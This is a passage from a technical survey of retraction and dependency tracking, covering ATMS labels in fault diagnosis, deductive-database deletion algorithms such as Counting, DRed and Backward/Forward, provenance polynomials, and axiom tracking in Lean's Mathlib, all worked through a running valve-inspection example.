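where *p*ᵢ is the probability that candidate *i* is the true one. Entropy is high when many candidates are about equally likely, and zero when one is certain. If each part fails independently with a probability of 1 percent, then Add1 and Mul1 each have a probability of 47.8 percent after the two measurements. The best thing to measure next is the output of Mul1, because the two leading candidates predict different values for it.

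The rest of the example shows the risk of stopping early. The output of Mul1 is 6, as it should be, and the probability that Add1 is the only broken part rises to 94.2 percent. De Kleer and Williams suggest 90 percent as a possible point for ending a diagnosis, with a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious. Stopping there would have given the wrong answer, because Add1 works. The next measurement shows that Mul2 puts out 4, which proves that Mul2 and at least one other part are broken. After one more measurement, the program gives a probability of 97 percent to the correct answer, that only Mul2 and Add2 are broken. Mul2's output was 2 too low and Add2 added 2 too much, so the errors canceled out in the measurement that looked correct. Add1, Mul1 and Mul3 each still have a 1 percent chance of being broken as well, and there is nothing left to measure.

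The failure rates of circuit parts come from manufacturers or past experience, but few teams have such figures for written entries. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful when one person planted several entries or wrote them from the same misread manual. De Kleer and Williams say that their approach could handle dependent faults only with a great deal of data. The minimal candidates can also mislead, because a larger set of broken parts that includes a minimal candidate is not always a possible diagnosis, as de Kleer (1992) points out in *Characterizing diagnoses and systems*. For instance, if engineers know how a part behaves when it fails, adding a second failure can invalidate an explanation that worked with one.

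Missing inferences do little harm to this method. If the program misses a prediction, it finds fewer nogoods and rules out fewer candidates, but it never rules out the true one. An incomplete justification is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer cited only B and C for E. E's label is then {B, C}, and the strain gauge produces the nogood {B, C, S}, without A. C, the accurate reading of 520, is now the only entry that can explain both conflicts by itself. A, the false unit, can explain them only in combination with B or S.

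### When labels explode

Suppose the team may restart the line only after *k* checks have passed, and that either of two inspectors can vouch for each check. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the assumptions that the first and second inspectors of check *i* are right. The label of each check has two environments, {*a*ᵢ} and {*b*ᵢ}. The label of the entry "restart the line" must include every way of choosing one inspector for each check:

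{*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ}, where each *x*ᵢ is either *a*ᵢ or *b*ᵢ.

There are 2ᵏ of these environments. None contains another and none is contradictory, so the system can't discard any. Ten checks produce 1,024 environments and thirty produce more than a billion, although the store has only two justifications for each check and one more for the restart. Ngair and Provan (1992), in *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving*, use a similar construction to prove that labels can grow exponentially. They also show that limiting the length of justifications or of chains of justifications doesn't prevent this growth.

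De Kleer argued that such cases were hard to create without clever design, and that the system was practical even with a thousand assumptions. That may have been fair for circuits, where each part interacts with few others, but people using a shared store often confirm one another's findings. Adding a second inspector for a check makes the restart decision safer but also doubles the length of the decision's label.

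McAllester compared the ATMS with Boolean constraint propagation, the method in his own system. Both give the same answers about what follows from a set of premises. Propagation needs at most linear time and space for each question, while the ATMS can need exponential time and space to answer even one, including when the justifications are simple and contain no loops.

McAllester thought labels were worth having in two situations. The first is when they stay short, because looking up an answer is then faster than relabeling the store. The second is when a task such as diagnosis can use the smallest sets of assumptions behind a conclusion, which labels list and propagation doesn't provide. But someone looking for a single fault doesn't need the full lists. McAllester also knew of no demonstration that an ATMS was faster than ordinary backtracking at listing all the solutions to a search problem,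 a task for which de Kleer had recommended it.

Updating a label can be hard even when no label going in has more than three environments. Furuya and Miyano (1992), in *NP-complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS*, prove that deciding whether a new justification contributes any consistent environment is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each a choice of three alternatives such as "*p* or *q* or not-*r*". Each clause becomes an entry whose label lists its three alternatives as separate assumptions, and every pair such as *p* and not-*p* becomes a nogood. A new justification then supports a target entry from all the clauses together. A consistent environment for the target must contain one alternative from each clause and no contradictory pair, and any such set of assumptions solves the formula. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution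 is a standard NP-complete problem, so the label problem is NP-complete too.

Furuya and Miyano's second result is that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a new justification adds an environment that the existing label doesn't already cover. This holds even in a store without nogoods. In the worst case, every known method may therefore need exponential time to establish that a new justification adds nothing to the label.

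The number of assumptions matters far more than the number of entries. For a store with *c* assumptions, *n* entries and justifications of total length *l*, Ngair and Provan give an upper bound on the running time proportional to

*c* · *l* · *n* · 2³ᶜ.

Only *c* is in the exponent, so a team could limit the computation by tracking a few doubtful premises as assumptions and treating the rest as certain. But it would have to decide in advance which premises to doubt, and it would probably not pick the unit of sensor 7. If A is treated as certain, E's label is {B, C}, as if the engineer had never cited the unit, and nobody can check what would follow without A.

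### Shortening the labels

DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, shorten labels by turning a derived entry into an assumption. In the restart example, the labels of entries derived from "check 1 passed" would include that entry itself instead of its two inspectors. The restart entry would then have one environment, the set of *k* checks, instead of 2ᵏ environments of inspectors. Their program makes this substitution when a combination of labels might exceed about 50 environments.

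The shorter labels mean more work when a reader asks a question. If the reader trusts a certain set of inspectors, the program has to work out which checks follow from that set and add them to it before it can do the subset test. If the program turned every entry into an assumption, each label would have a single environment, and the program would do all the reasoning after the reader asked, in time linear in the size of the justifications. The method thus covers the whole range between de Kleer's labels and propagation.

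DeCoste and Collins tested it in a program that reasons about the behavior of physical systems. On a model of a mechanical linkage, the average label shrank from 9.91 environments to 1.46, and the running time fell from 479.9 seconds to 244.4. On a smaller model, of liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5. Their program still lacked many of the optimizations in de Kleer's, so these figures may understate the gain.

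The short label for the restart no longer shows which inspectors it depends on. A program that needs this information, such as the General Diagnostic Engine, has to expand the label again or protect it from compression. The savings also shrink as readers ask about more distinct sets of assumptions, because the program must expand each set separately. A store in which every reader has a personal list of distrusted premises would generate many such sets.

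### Computing only part of the labels

Other researchers kept de Kleer's form of label but computed only the environments they expected to need. *Focusing the ATMS* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1988) addresses problems with enormous search spaces where a program needs to visit only a small fraction of the possibilities to find a solution. Existing ATMS techniques, it reports, generally did badly on them. Ngair and Provan describe the paper's approach as directing the system to a small set of assumptions at a time and limiting how many an environment may contain. They object that it gives the system no way to choose a new focus if the first is unsatisfactory, so the problem solver has to manage the search itself.

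Their own algorithm, BF-ATMS, assigns a cost to every environment and finds those with the lowest cost first. The cost can be any measure that never falls when an environment gains an assumption, the simplest being the number of assumptions. The algorithm starts with a low limit, discards every environment above it during the updates, and raises the limit if the entry in question still has no environment. Discarding is safe because the updates only combine environments into larger ones, so an environment above the limit can't lead to one within it. At each stage, the labels contain every environment up to the limit, a property Ngair and Provan call bounded completeness.

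They tried it on a problem where one entry has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 environments of 16 assumptions each. With a limit of 8 assumptions, the program computed 656 environments for the whole store in 15 seconds, but none belonged to that entry. With a limit of 16, it ran out of memory after more than an hour. With a different cost function, which assigned 1 to one kind of assumption and 100 to the other, the program found a lowest-cost environment for every entry in less than 0.2 seconds. This gain depends on knowing in advance what kind of support to look for.

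Generating nogoods only as required can speed up diagnosis, because there can be far more nogoods than diagnoses. Ngair and Provan describe a family of circuits in which one wrong output produces 2ⁿ minimal nogoods but only 2*n* + 1 minimal diagnoses. For *n* = 15, that is 32,768 nogoods and 31 diagnoses. The General Diagnostic Engine collects the nogoods first, whereas Ngair and Provan's program generates them one at a time, as required to extend a partial diagnosis. Their program took 286 seconds to search for diagnoses of up to four broken parts, compared with 2,260 seconds for a program that tried combinations of parts without using nogoods.

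These methods give up completeness, which can cause mistakes in a store that people rely on for retraction. With a limit of two assumptions, E in the valve store would have an empty label because it needs three, and F, H and G would have only {D}. If the inspector then withdrew the report of a crack while A, B and C still stood, the labels would show no reason to shut the line, although the recorded overpressure would still be one. The system would also miss the nogood {A, C, K} and would treat a reader who trusted all three as consistent. An empty label means that the entry has no support within the limit, and a team that reads it as no support at all will retract too much.

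## Deductive databases that delete and rederive

A deductive database stores facts together with rules for deriving more facts from them. Many work out every consequence in advance and store the results, a technique called materialization, so that a query takes only a lookup. When someone deletes a fact, the database has to remove every stored consequence that no longer follows. This is the same task as retraction in a truth maintenance system, but with hundreds of millions or even billions of entries.

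Motik, Nenov and colleagues (2015) note in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation* that truth maintenance systems can update conclusions when facts change, but that tracking the dependencies often takes too much time and memory on large datasets. A deductive database can avoid this tracking because it holds the rules. Rerunning a rule on the same facts gives the same result, so the database can discard the record of how it reached a conclusion and search for a derivation when it needs one.

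Many of these databases use the rule language Datalog, in which a rule has the form

*H* ← *B*₁ ∧ … ∧ *B*ₙ,

meaning that *H* holds whenever *B*₁ to *B*ₙ all hold. Rules contain variables, so the single rule "a valve is damaged if the line through it leaks" covers every valve in a plant. Applying a rule to particular facts gives a derivation, which is the counterpart of a justification. To run the database algorithms on the valve store, suppose that rules rather than engineers produced its six justifications.

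The materialization of a set of premises is the smallest set that contains the premises and everything the rules derive from its members. After a deletion, the correct result is the materialization of the remaining premises. Requiring the smallest set excludes facts whose only support is circular. After A and D are deleted, the set {B, C} meets the definition, so F and H are not in the materialization.

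Deleting a premise is harder than adding one, because after an addition the program can carry on deriving from the new fact. These algorithms let users delete only premises, not derived entries such as G, "shut the line". Deleting G directly would mean choosing which premise or rule behind it to give up, and several choices would be equally defensible.

### Counting derivations

*Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) introduced two of the standard algorithms. The simpler one, Counting, stores the number of derivations each entry has, but not the derivations themselves. When the program deletes an entry, it subtracts one from the count of every entry that the deleted one helped derive, and removes any entry whose count reaches zero.

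In the valve store, F has a count of 3, for its derivations from E, D and H. Every other entry, including the premises, has a count of 1. When the team deletes A, the count of E falls to 0, so the program deletes E too, and the count of F falls to 2. The program then stops with the right result, without checking H or G.

Then the team deletes D. The count of F falls to 1, and the program keeps F because it is also derived from H. H has a count of 1 because it is derived from F. F, H and the order to shut the line all stay, although nothing outside the loop supports them.

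In *Incremental Materialisation in Datalog and Its Relationship to Stream Reasoning*, Motik (2015) compares this problem to a weakness in how some programming languages manage memory. A program that frees an object only when nothing refers to it will never free two objects that refer to each other. Counting is therefore reliable only for rules that cannot form loops. For those rules it is hard to improve on, because it examines only the derivations that the deletion changes.

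One way to repair it is to keep a separate count for each round of derivation. With all four premises in place, the rules derive E from A, B and C in round 1, and F from D. In round 2 they derive F again, from E, and also H. In round 3 they derive F from H, and also G. The derivation of F from H counts only in round 3, so it can't justify the F used to derive H in round 2. If the team deletes A and D, the counts for rounds 1, 2 and 3 fall to zero in turn, and all four derived entries are removed.

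But these counts can change even when the entries do not. If the team deletes only D, F first appears in round 2 instead of round 1, H moves to round 3, and G moves to round 4. The program has to correct all three counts, even though all three entries stay. Motik shows the same problem with an insertion, where adding a fact the database already contains requires updating every count around a loop.

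### Deleting too much and restoring the rest

Gupta and colleagues' other algorithm, Delete/Rederive (DRed), keeps no counts. It first removes every entry with a derivation that uses a deleted entry, directly or through other entries. It then puts back any removed entries that the rules can still derive from what is left, along with their consequences.

When the team deletes A, the program removes A, E, F, H and G, leaving only B, C and D. The rules can derive F from D, so the program restores F, then H, then G. When the team also deletes D, the program removes D, F, H and G. It cannot derive any of them from B and C, so it stops.

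These are almost the two passes of Doyle's module, except that DRed doesn't mark a current support for each entry, so it removes F, H and G whichever reason came first. In exchange, it needs no record of derivations. It can also update the database after someone changes a rule, so a team that found a mistake in its definition of overpressure could correct every conclusion that used that definition.

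Motik and colleagues use a small university example to show how much unnecessary work this can cause. John tutors mathematics and physics, and Peter tutors mathematics. Under the program's rules, anyone who tutors is a person, anything someone tutors is a course, a person who tutors a course is a teaching assistant, and a teaching assistant is a person. From the three premises, the program derives six facts: John and Peter are both persons and teaching assistants, and mathematics and physics are courses.

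If we delete the premise that John tutors mathematics, all six derived facts still hold. But DRed removes five of them, keeping only the fact that physics is a course, and then derives the five again. It temporarily removes even the fact that Peter is a person, because one derivation of his being a teaching assistant used the fact that mathematics is a course.

### Looking for support before deleting

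Motik and colleagues designed their Backward/Forward (B/F) algorithm to avoid this. Before removing an entry, the algorithm searches backward through the rules for another way to derive it. If it finds one, it keeps the entry and doesn't examine the entry's consequences.

Suppose the team deletes A. The program finds no other support for A or E and removes both. It then reaches F and searches for rules that could produce it. The rule that used D matches, and D is still a premise, so F stays and the deletion stops there.

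The program examines each entry only once in the backward search, so if it tries H before D and H leads back to F, it moves on to D instead of looping. The backward search only collects entries that might matter. The program then works forward from the premises among them to see which entries it can derive. With both A and D gone, the search from F collects F and H but no premise. F and H can be derived from each other, but the program can't derive either without a premise, so it removes both.

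| Algorithm | Stored besides entries and rules | After deleting A | After deleting D as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | one number per entry | removes E | wrongly keeps F, H and G |
| DRed | nothing | removes E, F, H and G, then restores F, H and G | removes F, H and G |
| B/F | nothing | removes E | removes F, H and G |

### Measured against starting again

A database can always discard its materialization and compute a new one. Larger deletions make this easier, because fewer premises remain, but make updating the old materialization harder. Motik and colleagues looked for the deletion size at which B/F took about as long as starting again, and compared the algorithms on deletions up to that size. They used RDFox, a database that keeps its data in memory, on a server with 256 gigabytes.

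LUBM and UOBM are artificial datasets about universities, with 134 million and 255 million premises. Claros describes art collections in museums and has 19 million premises. Claros-LE is a version with extra rules, chosen to be difficult. Times are in seconds.

| Dataset | Premises deleted | Starting again | DRed | B/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 5,000 | 101.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| UOBM | 100 | 3,482 | 8,798 | 5.4 |
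| UOBM | 68 million | 3,982 | 11,352 | 3,737 |
| Claros-LE | 7,500 | 4,855 | 7,419 | 19.5 |
| Claros-LE | 10,000 | 5,621 | 7,558 | 3,907 |

On LUBM, where most facts have few derivations, both DRed and B/F finish almost immediately. On UOBM, deleting 100 premises should remove only 160 of the 2.2 billion materialized facts. DRed removed 1.8 billion and then restored nearly all of them, which took well over twice as long as recomputing everything from scratch, while B/F examined about 800 facts.

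UOBM and Claros-LE are difficult because they contain relations that link everything in a group to everything else. In Claros-LE, for example, if one place is related to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is related to the third, and every relation also holds in reverse. A group of *n* places therefore produces *n*² facts with *n*³ derivations, so a thousand places give a million facts and a billion derivations. Deleting one link makes DRed remove every fact about the group and then rederive those that still hold.

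B/F does well if the deleted link still follows from others, because it may find another derivation in a single step. If the link no longer follows, B/F has to search the whole group to rule out every possible derivation. This explains the last two rows of the table. Deleting 7,500 premises left every group intact. Deleting 2,500 more removed a single place from one group, and the time rose from under 20 seconds to more than an hour.

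F and H are the smallest possible group of this kind. Larger groups could form in a shared store if people recorded findings that agree as supporting each other. Withdrawing a finding would then take little work while the others still supported it, but much more once they no longer did.

The deletion size at which B/F took about as long as starting again also varied widely. It was 27 percent of the premises on UOBM, 12 percent on the easier version of Claros, and 0.05 percent on Claros-LE. The number of premises withdrawn is thus a poor guide to how much work the withdrawal will cause.

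### Searching backward has its own cost

Both DRed and B/F must run rules backward, starting from a conclusion and looking for facts that would produce it. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2018) shows that this can take much longer than running the same rules forward.

One of their examples can be adapted to the maintenance team. Suppose there are 1,000 inspection reports, each naming valve V and a different second part. A rule links any two parts that appear in the same report. Running forward, the program goes through the reports one by one and makes about 4,000 matches. If the team then deletes the second part from every report, the program has to check, for each of those 1,000 parts, whether some remaining report still links it to V. If it searches for V first, it goes through all 1,000 reports for each part, or a million in total. Searching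 for the other part first would help, but the rule produces each link in both directions, so any fixed search order starts with V for half of the links.

Hu and colleagues reduce this work by bringing back the counts. Their version of DRed keeps two numbers for each entry, one for derivations by rules that can form part of a loop and one for all other derivations. The program can rely on the second number at any time. If it is above zero, the entry has support from outside any loop it belongs to, so the program keeps the entry. The program consults the loop count only after it has finished removing entries, because any derivation still counted then must come from entries that survived.

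In the valve store, F has two derivations from outside its loop, through E and D, and one from inside, through H. Deleting A reduces the outside count to 1, so F stays and the program stops. Deleting D then reduces it to 0, and the program removes F. This reduces the loop count of H to 0, so the program removes H, which reduces the loop count of F to 0. The program then looks for entries to restore, finds no remaining derivations, and removes G as well. It handles both deletions correctly using two small counts per entry, without any backward search.

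B/F's main strength is its backward search. For this algorithm, Hu and colleagues keep only the count of derivations outside loops. The program checks that count first and searches backward only through rules that can form loops.

They tested the four algorithms by deleting 1,000 premises from several datasets. DRed gained the most, on an artificial network of 100,000 nodes and a million links, where the rules list the lengths of paths from one starting node. The counts reduced its average time there from 28 minutes to 10.5 seconds. B/F took 253 seconds without the counts and 247 with them, because it still had to search backward through the rule for extending a path. On UOBM, with a slightly different set of rules from the earlier tests, the counts reduced DRed's time from 1,186 seconds to 179 and B/F's from 32 seconds to 1.2.

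To measure how much time the counts added, Hu and colleagues computed materializations from scratch with and without them. Keeping two counts per fact increased the time by about 7 percent in the worst case, on Claros-LE, and by 1 to 5 percent on most of the other datasets.

A program can sort derivations this way because it has all the rules in advance and can identify which ones could form a loop. In a store where people add justifications one at a time, the classification can change. For instance, the derivation of H from F became part of a loop only when the second engineer recorded H as a reason for F. The store would have to detect this and move the derivation from one count to the other, or it would make the same mistake as plain Counting.

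### Facts that hold for a time

Some entries are true only for a period, such as a valve's rating, which holds until the plant replaces the valve. DatalogMTL extends Datalog by attaching a time interval to every fact and allowing rules to refer to earlier or later times. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations*, give an example from their work on electrical transformers. A rule reports a fault in the oil if sensors have detected two gases and the concentration of each has exceeded its limit at some point in the past ten minutes.

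Rules about time can produce facts forever. If a pump needs service ten days after each service, one service implies an endless series of them. The database therefore stores the facts for a finite stretch of time and a pattern that repeats before and after it. Finding the pattern takes much of the running time, since the program has to compare the facts in many intervals. Zhao and colleagues adapted DRed so that after a change it looks for patterns only among the facts that the change affects.

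The method was compared with recomputing everything from scratch on three datasets. On a version of LUBM with times attached, deleting 100 facts took about 12 minutes instead of 13.5 hours. On iTemporal, an artificial dataset whose rules form many loops, deleting 100 facts was only about six times faster, because the program first removed more than 244,000 facts.

The third dataset contains 62 million weather observations. Deleting 100 of them took 10 seconds, compared with roughly 700 for starting again. But when Zhao and colleagues deleted 10 percent of the observations, their method took about 1,400 seconds, twice as long as starting again. The four rules for this dataset form no loops and add fewer than half a million facts to the 62 million, so there is little earlier work to reuse. A store that consists mostly of observations, with few conclusions built on them, would also be faster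 to rebuild than to update after a large withdrawal.

### Writing the reasons as a polynomial

These algorithms can determine whether an entry still holds, but they do not record why. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) annotates each entry with a polynomial that records how it was derived. Each premise has its own variable. Multiplication joins entries used together in one derivation, and addition joins alternative derivations.

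Write *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for the premises A, B, C and D. The polynomial of E is *abc*. Ignoring the loop with H for the moment, the polynomial of F is

*abc* + *d*.

Setting *a* to zero shows what happens without A. E becomes 0, so it has lost its support, and F becomes *d*, so it now depends only on the inspector's report. Setting *d* to zero as well makes F 0.

De Kleer's labels contain similar information, since the label of F is {A, B, C} and {D}. A polynomial also records when a derivation uses the same premise twice and when several derivations use the same premises, and it keeps derivations that a label would drop because a subset of their premises is enough.

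Green and colleagues contrast polynomials with an earlier method that lists every premise that contributed to an entry. For F, the list is {A, B, C, D}. This list can't show whether F survives the loss of A, because it would be the same if F needed all four premises together. The rollback test described earlier lacked the same information.

The same polynomial gives different information about F depending on what replaces its variables and operations. With the number 1 for each premise and ordinary arithmetic, *abc* + *d* gives 2, the number of ways to derive F. With "trusted" or "distrusted" for each premise, "and" for multiplication and "or" for addition, it gives whether a particular reader should accept F. The variables can also be the times needed to check each premise again, with multiplication replaced by adding times and addition by taking the smaller. If A, B and C take an hour each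 and D takes two hours, the result for F is the smaller of 3 and 2, so the quickest way to confirm the damage is to inspect the valve again. Green and colleagues prove that substituting into the finished polynomial always gives the same answer as doing the calculation directly.

Loops need more than a polynomial. Including H gives two equations,

*F* = *abc* + *d* + *H* and *H* = *F*,

and therefore *F* = *abc* + *d* + *F*. Starting with 0 for *F* and repeatedly substituting the result gives *abc* + *d*, then 2*abc* + 2*d*, then 3*abc* + 3*d*, and so on without end, because a derivation can go around the loop any number of times. The solution has infinite coefficients. If the second engineer's rule had also needed another premise *p*, the equation would be *F* = *abc* + *d* + *pF*, with the solution

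(*abc* + *d*)(1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …),

which has infinitely many different terms.

The equations remain short and handle retraction correctly. When *a* and *d* are both zero, the first case reduces to *F* = *F*. Any value satisfies that equation, but the procedure starts from 0 and stays there, so *F* has no support. Taking the smallest solution is the algebraic version of requiring well-founded support.

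### What systems store instead

Writing polynomials out in full can take an enormous amount of space even without loops. In the earlier example of restarting a line after *k* checks, each with two inspectors, the polynomial is

(*a*₁ + *b*₁)(*a*₂ + *b*₂) … (*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ).

In this form, each extra check adds only two variables. Multiplying out the polynomial gives as many terms as de Kleer's label has environments. A practical system therefore stores the pieces separately and combines them only to answer a query.

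Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues describe such a system, ORCHESTRA, in *Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance*. It is a prototype for biology databases that import data from one another. Each time a rule produces a result, the system adds a row to a table, recording the values the rule used. For the valve store it would need six rows, one for each justification in Doyle's module. It can recover an entry's expression by following the rows back to the premises.

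Each participating database decides which sources and rules it trusts. One record in their example has the expression

*m*₁(*p*₃) + *m*₄(*p*₁*p*₂),

where each *p* is a source record and each *m* is a rule that translates data from one database to another. A laboratory that distrusts *p*₁ and *p*₂ can still accept the result, since *p*₃ supports it through rule *m*₁. A laboratory that distrusts *p*₂ and the rule *m*₁ has to reject it. In a shared store, the same method would let a reader distrust one writer's way of drawing conclusions without rejecting the observations that writer used.

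Loops are still a problem when the derivations are stored. After a deletion, ORCHESTRA may have a group of records that can be derived from one another but not from any source. Before it can finish the update, it has to check whether these records can be traced back to the original data and remove those that can't.

ProvSQL, an extension to the PostgreSQL database, also keeps deleted rows in their tables and marks each deletion by changing the row's provenance, according to its *data modification* documentation. Users can then undo a deletion or ask what would follow if they had never made it. This suits retraction, but deleting rows doesn't shrink the table.

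### Storing derivations or finding them again

A database can store derivations, which takes space all the time but makes deletions easier, or discard them and search again at each deletion. The counts of Hu and colleagues fall in between, since they record that a derivation exists but not which one.

The number of derivations in the tests by Motik and colleagues indicates how much space storing them would take. LUBM has 212.5 million derivations for 182.4 million facts, or little more than one each. Storing them all would take fairly little space but bring little benefit, because searching is already fast. Claros-LE has 12.9 billion derivations for 534 million facts, or about 24 each. Searching is slowest on this dataset, and storing every derivation would also take the most space. Large groups of interlinked facts cause both the slow searches and the high number of derivations, so neither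 approach avoids the difficulty.

Storing justifications becomes more attractive when people or language models write the entries. A person who adds a conclusion usually cites only a few reasons, so there are few justifications to store compared with the billions that rules can generate. Searching for a lost derivation, however, may be impossible. A database can recover the link from A to E by rerunning the rule, which uses the unit. If an engineer worked out E by hand and left the unit out of the justification, there is no rule to rerun. Someone would have to ask the engineer or have a language model rebuild the entry, which may not give the same result twice.

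## Proof libraries that list the axioms behind each theorem

A computer-checked proof must include every reason it depends on, unlike an engineer's written note. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if anything is missing. In Lean, the engineer could not have derived E, the overpressure of valve V, from the rating and the sensor reading alone, because comparing them also requires a unit.

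Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, is a shared store of concepts with complete records of this kind. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. Contributors may use AI if they disclose it, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. In Tau Ceti, a newer library built on Mathlib, AI systems write everything, following plans that people review.

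### From a theorem back to its axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so it corresponds to a premise. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms. One of them, `Classical.choice`, provides an element of any nonempty collection. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through other theorems.

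An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then gives a warning but lets other theorems use the unproved one. As the manual chapter Lean's *Axioms* explains, `sorry` works by bringing in a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The following file has one such gap:

```lean
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry

theorem last_first (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + (a + b) :=
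  swap_sum (a + b) c

theorem first_last (a b c : Nat) : c + (a + b) = a + b + c :=
  (last_first a b c).symm

theorem add_nothing (a : Nat) : a + 0 = a := rfl
```

The first theorem states that the order of addition doesn't matter, but its proof is missing. The second applies the first to the numbers *a* + *b* and *c*. The third swaps the two sides of the second's equation without referring to the first. The last follows directly from the definition of addition.

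| Theorem | What its proof cites | Axioms listed |
|---|---|---|
| `swap_sum` | nothing, since the proof is missing | `sorryAx` |
| `last_first` | `swap_sum` | `sorryAx` |
| `first_last` | `last_first` | `sorryAx` |
| `add_nothing` | nothing | none |

If someone replaces `sorry` with a proof, the mark disappears from all three theorems at the next check. The mark shows only that a proof is missing somewhere, so it would look the same if the first theorem were false, for example because the author typed a minus sign in place of each plus.

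The list of axioms doesn't show where a proof's gaps are. Two gaps in different files both appear as `sorryAx`, and the list omits the theorems between each gap and the theorem being checked. *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`?* (Colboubrani, 2025) describes tracing them manually by printing one proof, then the proofs it cites, and so on. Another command, `#print dependents`, lists the theorems in a file that rely on a given one.

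Lean keeps better track of proofs that rely on running a compiled program, which the kernel doesn't check. Each time a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean creates a separate axiom stating exactly what the program is supposed to have established. These axioms serve the same purpose as de Kleer's extra assumptions for doubtful justifications. A project can also store the expected list of axioms for a theorem and have Lean report an error if an update to another library changes that list.

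### One proof, one environment

A theorem's list of axioms is like a de Kleer label with a single environment, because the theorem has one proof, which uses one set of axioms. This keeps the list short. In the earlier restart example, the proof would cite one inspector for each of the *k* checks, whereas the label needs 2ᵏ environments.

But the list can't show whether a theorem would survive the loss of an axiom. Suppose the valve team enters A, B, C and D as axioms and proves F (V is damaged) from the overpressure. The list for F is A, B and C. If the team withdraws A, the proof of F fails, and so do the proofs of H and G that depend on F, even though D, the crack the inspector found, is still in the store. The team has then retracted too much until someone notices and writes a new proof of F from D.

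The list can also include axioms that a theorem doesn't need. In Colboubrani's example, Lean reports that the rule (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*) for natural numbers depends on an axiom about when two statements are equal. A plain proof by induction would not use that axiom.

A proof in Lean can cite only theorems that Lean has already checked, which prevents circular support. If H rests on F, no one can later use H to prove F.

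### Rechecking after a change

When a contributor changes a definition in Mathlib, Lean rechecks the files that build on it and reports an error wherever a proof no longer works. The change can't enter the main version until every file passes, so the contributor must first repair or remove everything it broke, and readers never see a half-updated library. In Doyle's module, by contrast, a reader could find the order to shut the line temporarily marked *out*.

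A proof can fail even though its theorem is true. Many proofs use tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps automatically. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues explain in *Growing Mathlib* (2025) that a general simplification tactic may produce a different result after someone adds a new theorem for it to use, causing the next step of an old proof to fail. Gerbscheid found in *changing a proof can break a later proof* (2025) that even replacing one valid proof with another can break a later one. Contributors can therefore use errors to find the proofs that need attention, but a person or an AI system has to work out whether to repair the proof or give up the theorem.

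The checking itself takes little time. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares programs that recheck the entire library from a 5.9-gigabyte file of finished proofs. The fastest takes 63 seconds, and the listed ratios imply a reference time of about 34 minutes. Building the library from its source text takes longer because Lean must also run the tactics that construct the proofs. Mathlib's instructions tell users to download compiled files first, since building without them is "very slow".

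Large revisions take far more human work. Between 2021 and 2023, the community moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which could not run the old code. Baanen and colleagues report that the main effort took ten months and covered about a million lines, even though a program did a first translation of each file. When contributors couldn't translate something faithfully, they left a note describing the problem and their workaround. They finished with more than 5,000 of these notes, about 1,500 of which remained in August 2025. About 1,500 proposed changes to the library were also open at that time.

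Mathlib's rule that everything must pass does not cover the many outside projects that use the library. These projects can stay on an old version indefinitely, but Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that they then miss any corrections in the new one. Guu's project had to join two large collections of proofs written for different versions of Lean and Mathlib, and had to update one of them before starting to connect them.

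### Correct proofs from a wrong definition

The engineer could still have made the mistake about sensor 7 in Lean, by defining "the pressure in kilopascals on V" as the number that sensor 7 shows. By this definition, a reading of 520 means that the pressure exceeds the rating of 400, so the kernel accepts a proof of E from B and C. Every theorem about overpressure follows correctly from the definition, even though the definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. `#print axioms` doesn't list the assumption about the unit, because that assumption is now part of the definition and no longer a premise.

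The kernel can have bugs, and in July the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that a malicious program could have used to get a false proof accepted. But even a kernel without bugs would accept the engineer's definition. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the checker but differs from the mathematics its author intended. In a discussion started by rzeta0 (2024), Daniel Weber gave an extreme example, a definition that gives the name "Goldbach conjecture" to the equation 1 + 1 = 2. The real conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is much harder to prove.

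Guu describes a less obvious case, in which a library defines "prime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. The library can then include a valid proof that every "prime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense will believe something false, since 2 and 3 are counterexamples, and may pass the mistake on to other work.

Some definitions deliberately depart from ordinary usage. Mathlib, for instance, defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so that authors can write an integral without first proving that it exists. A theorem that an integral equals 0 may therefore hold only because the function has no integral. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects odd but valid theorems that result from Mathlib's choices of definition.

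*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 statements that accidentally failed to express the intended mathematics. In 48 percent of these cases the Lean statement misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and in 35 percent its author overlooked how Lean represents something. Most of the rest came from unstated conventions or errors in the source.

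One faulty definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + *x* + 5, but it required the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd. In Lean, every power above a polynomial's degree has a coefficient of 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Any theorem of the form "if all the coefficients of *f* are odd, then …" would have been provable, whatever came after "then". The corrected definition checks only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

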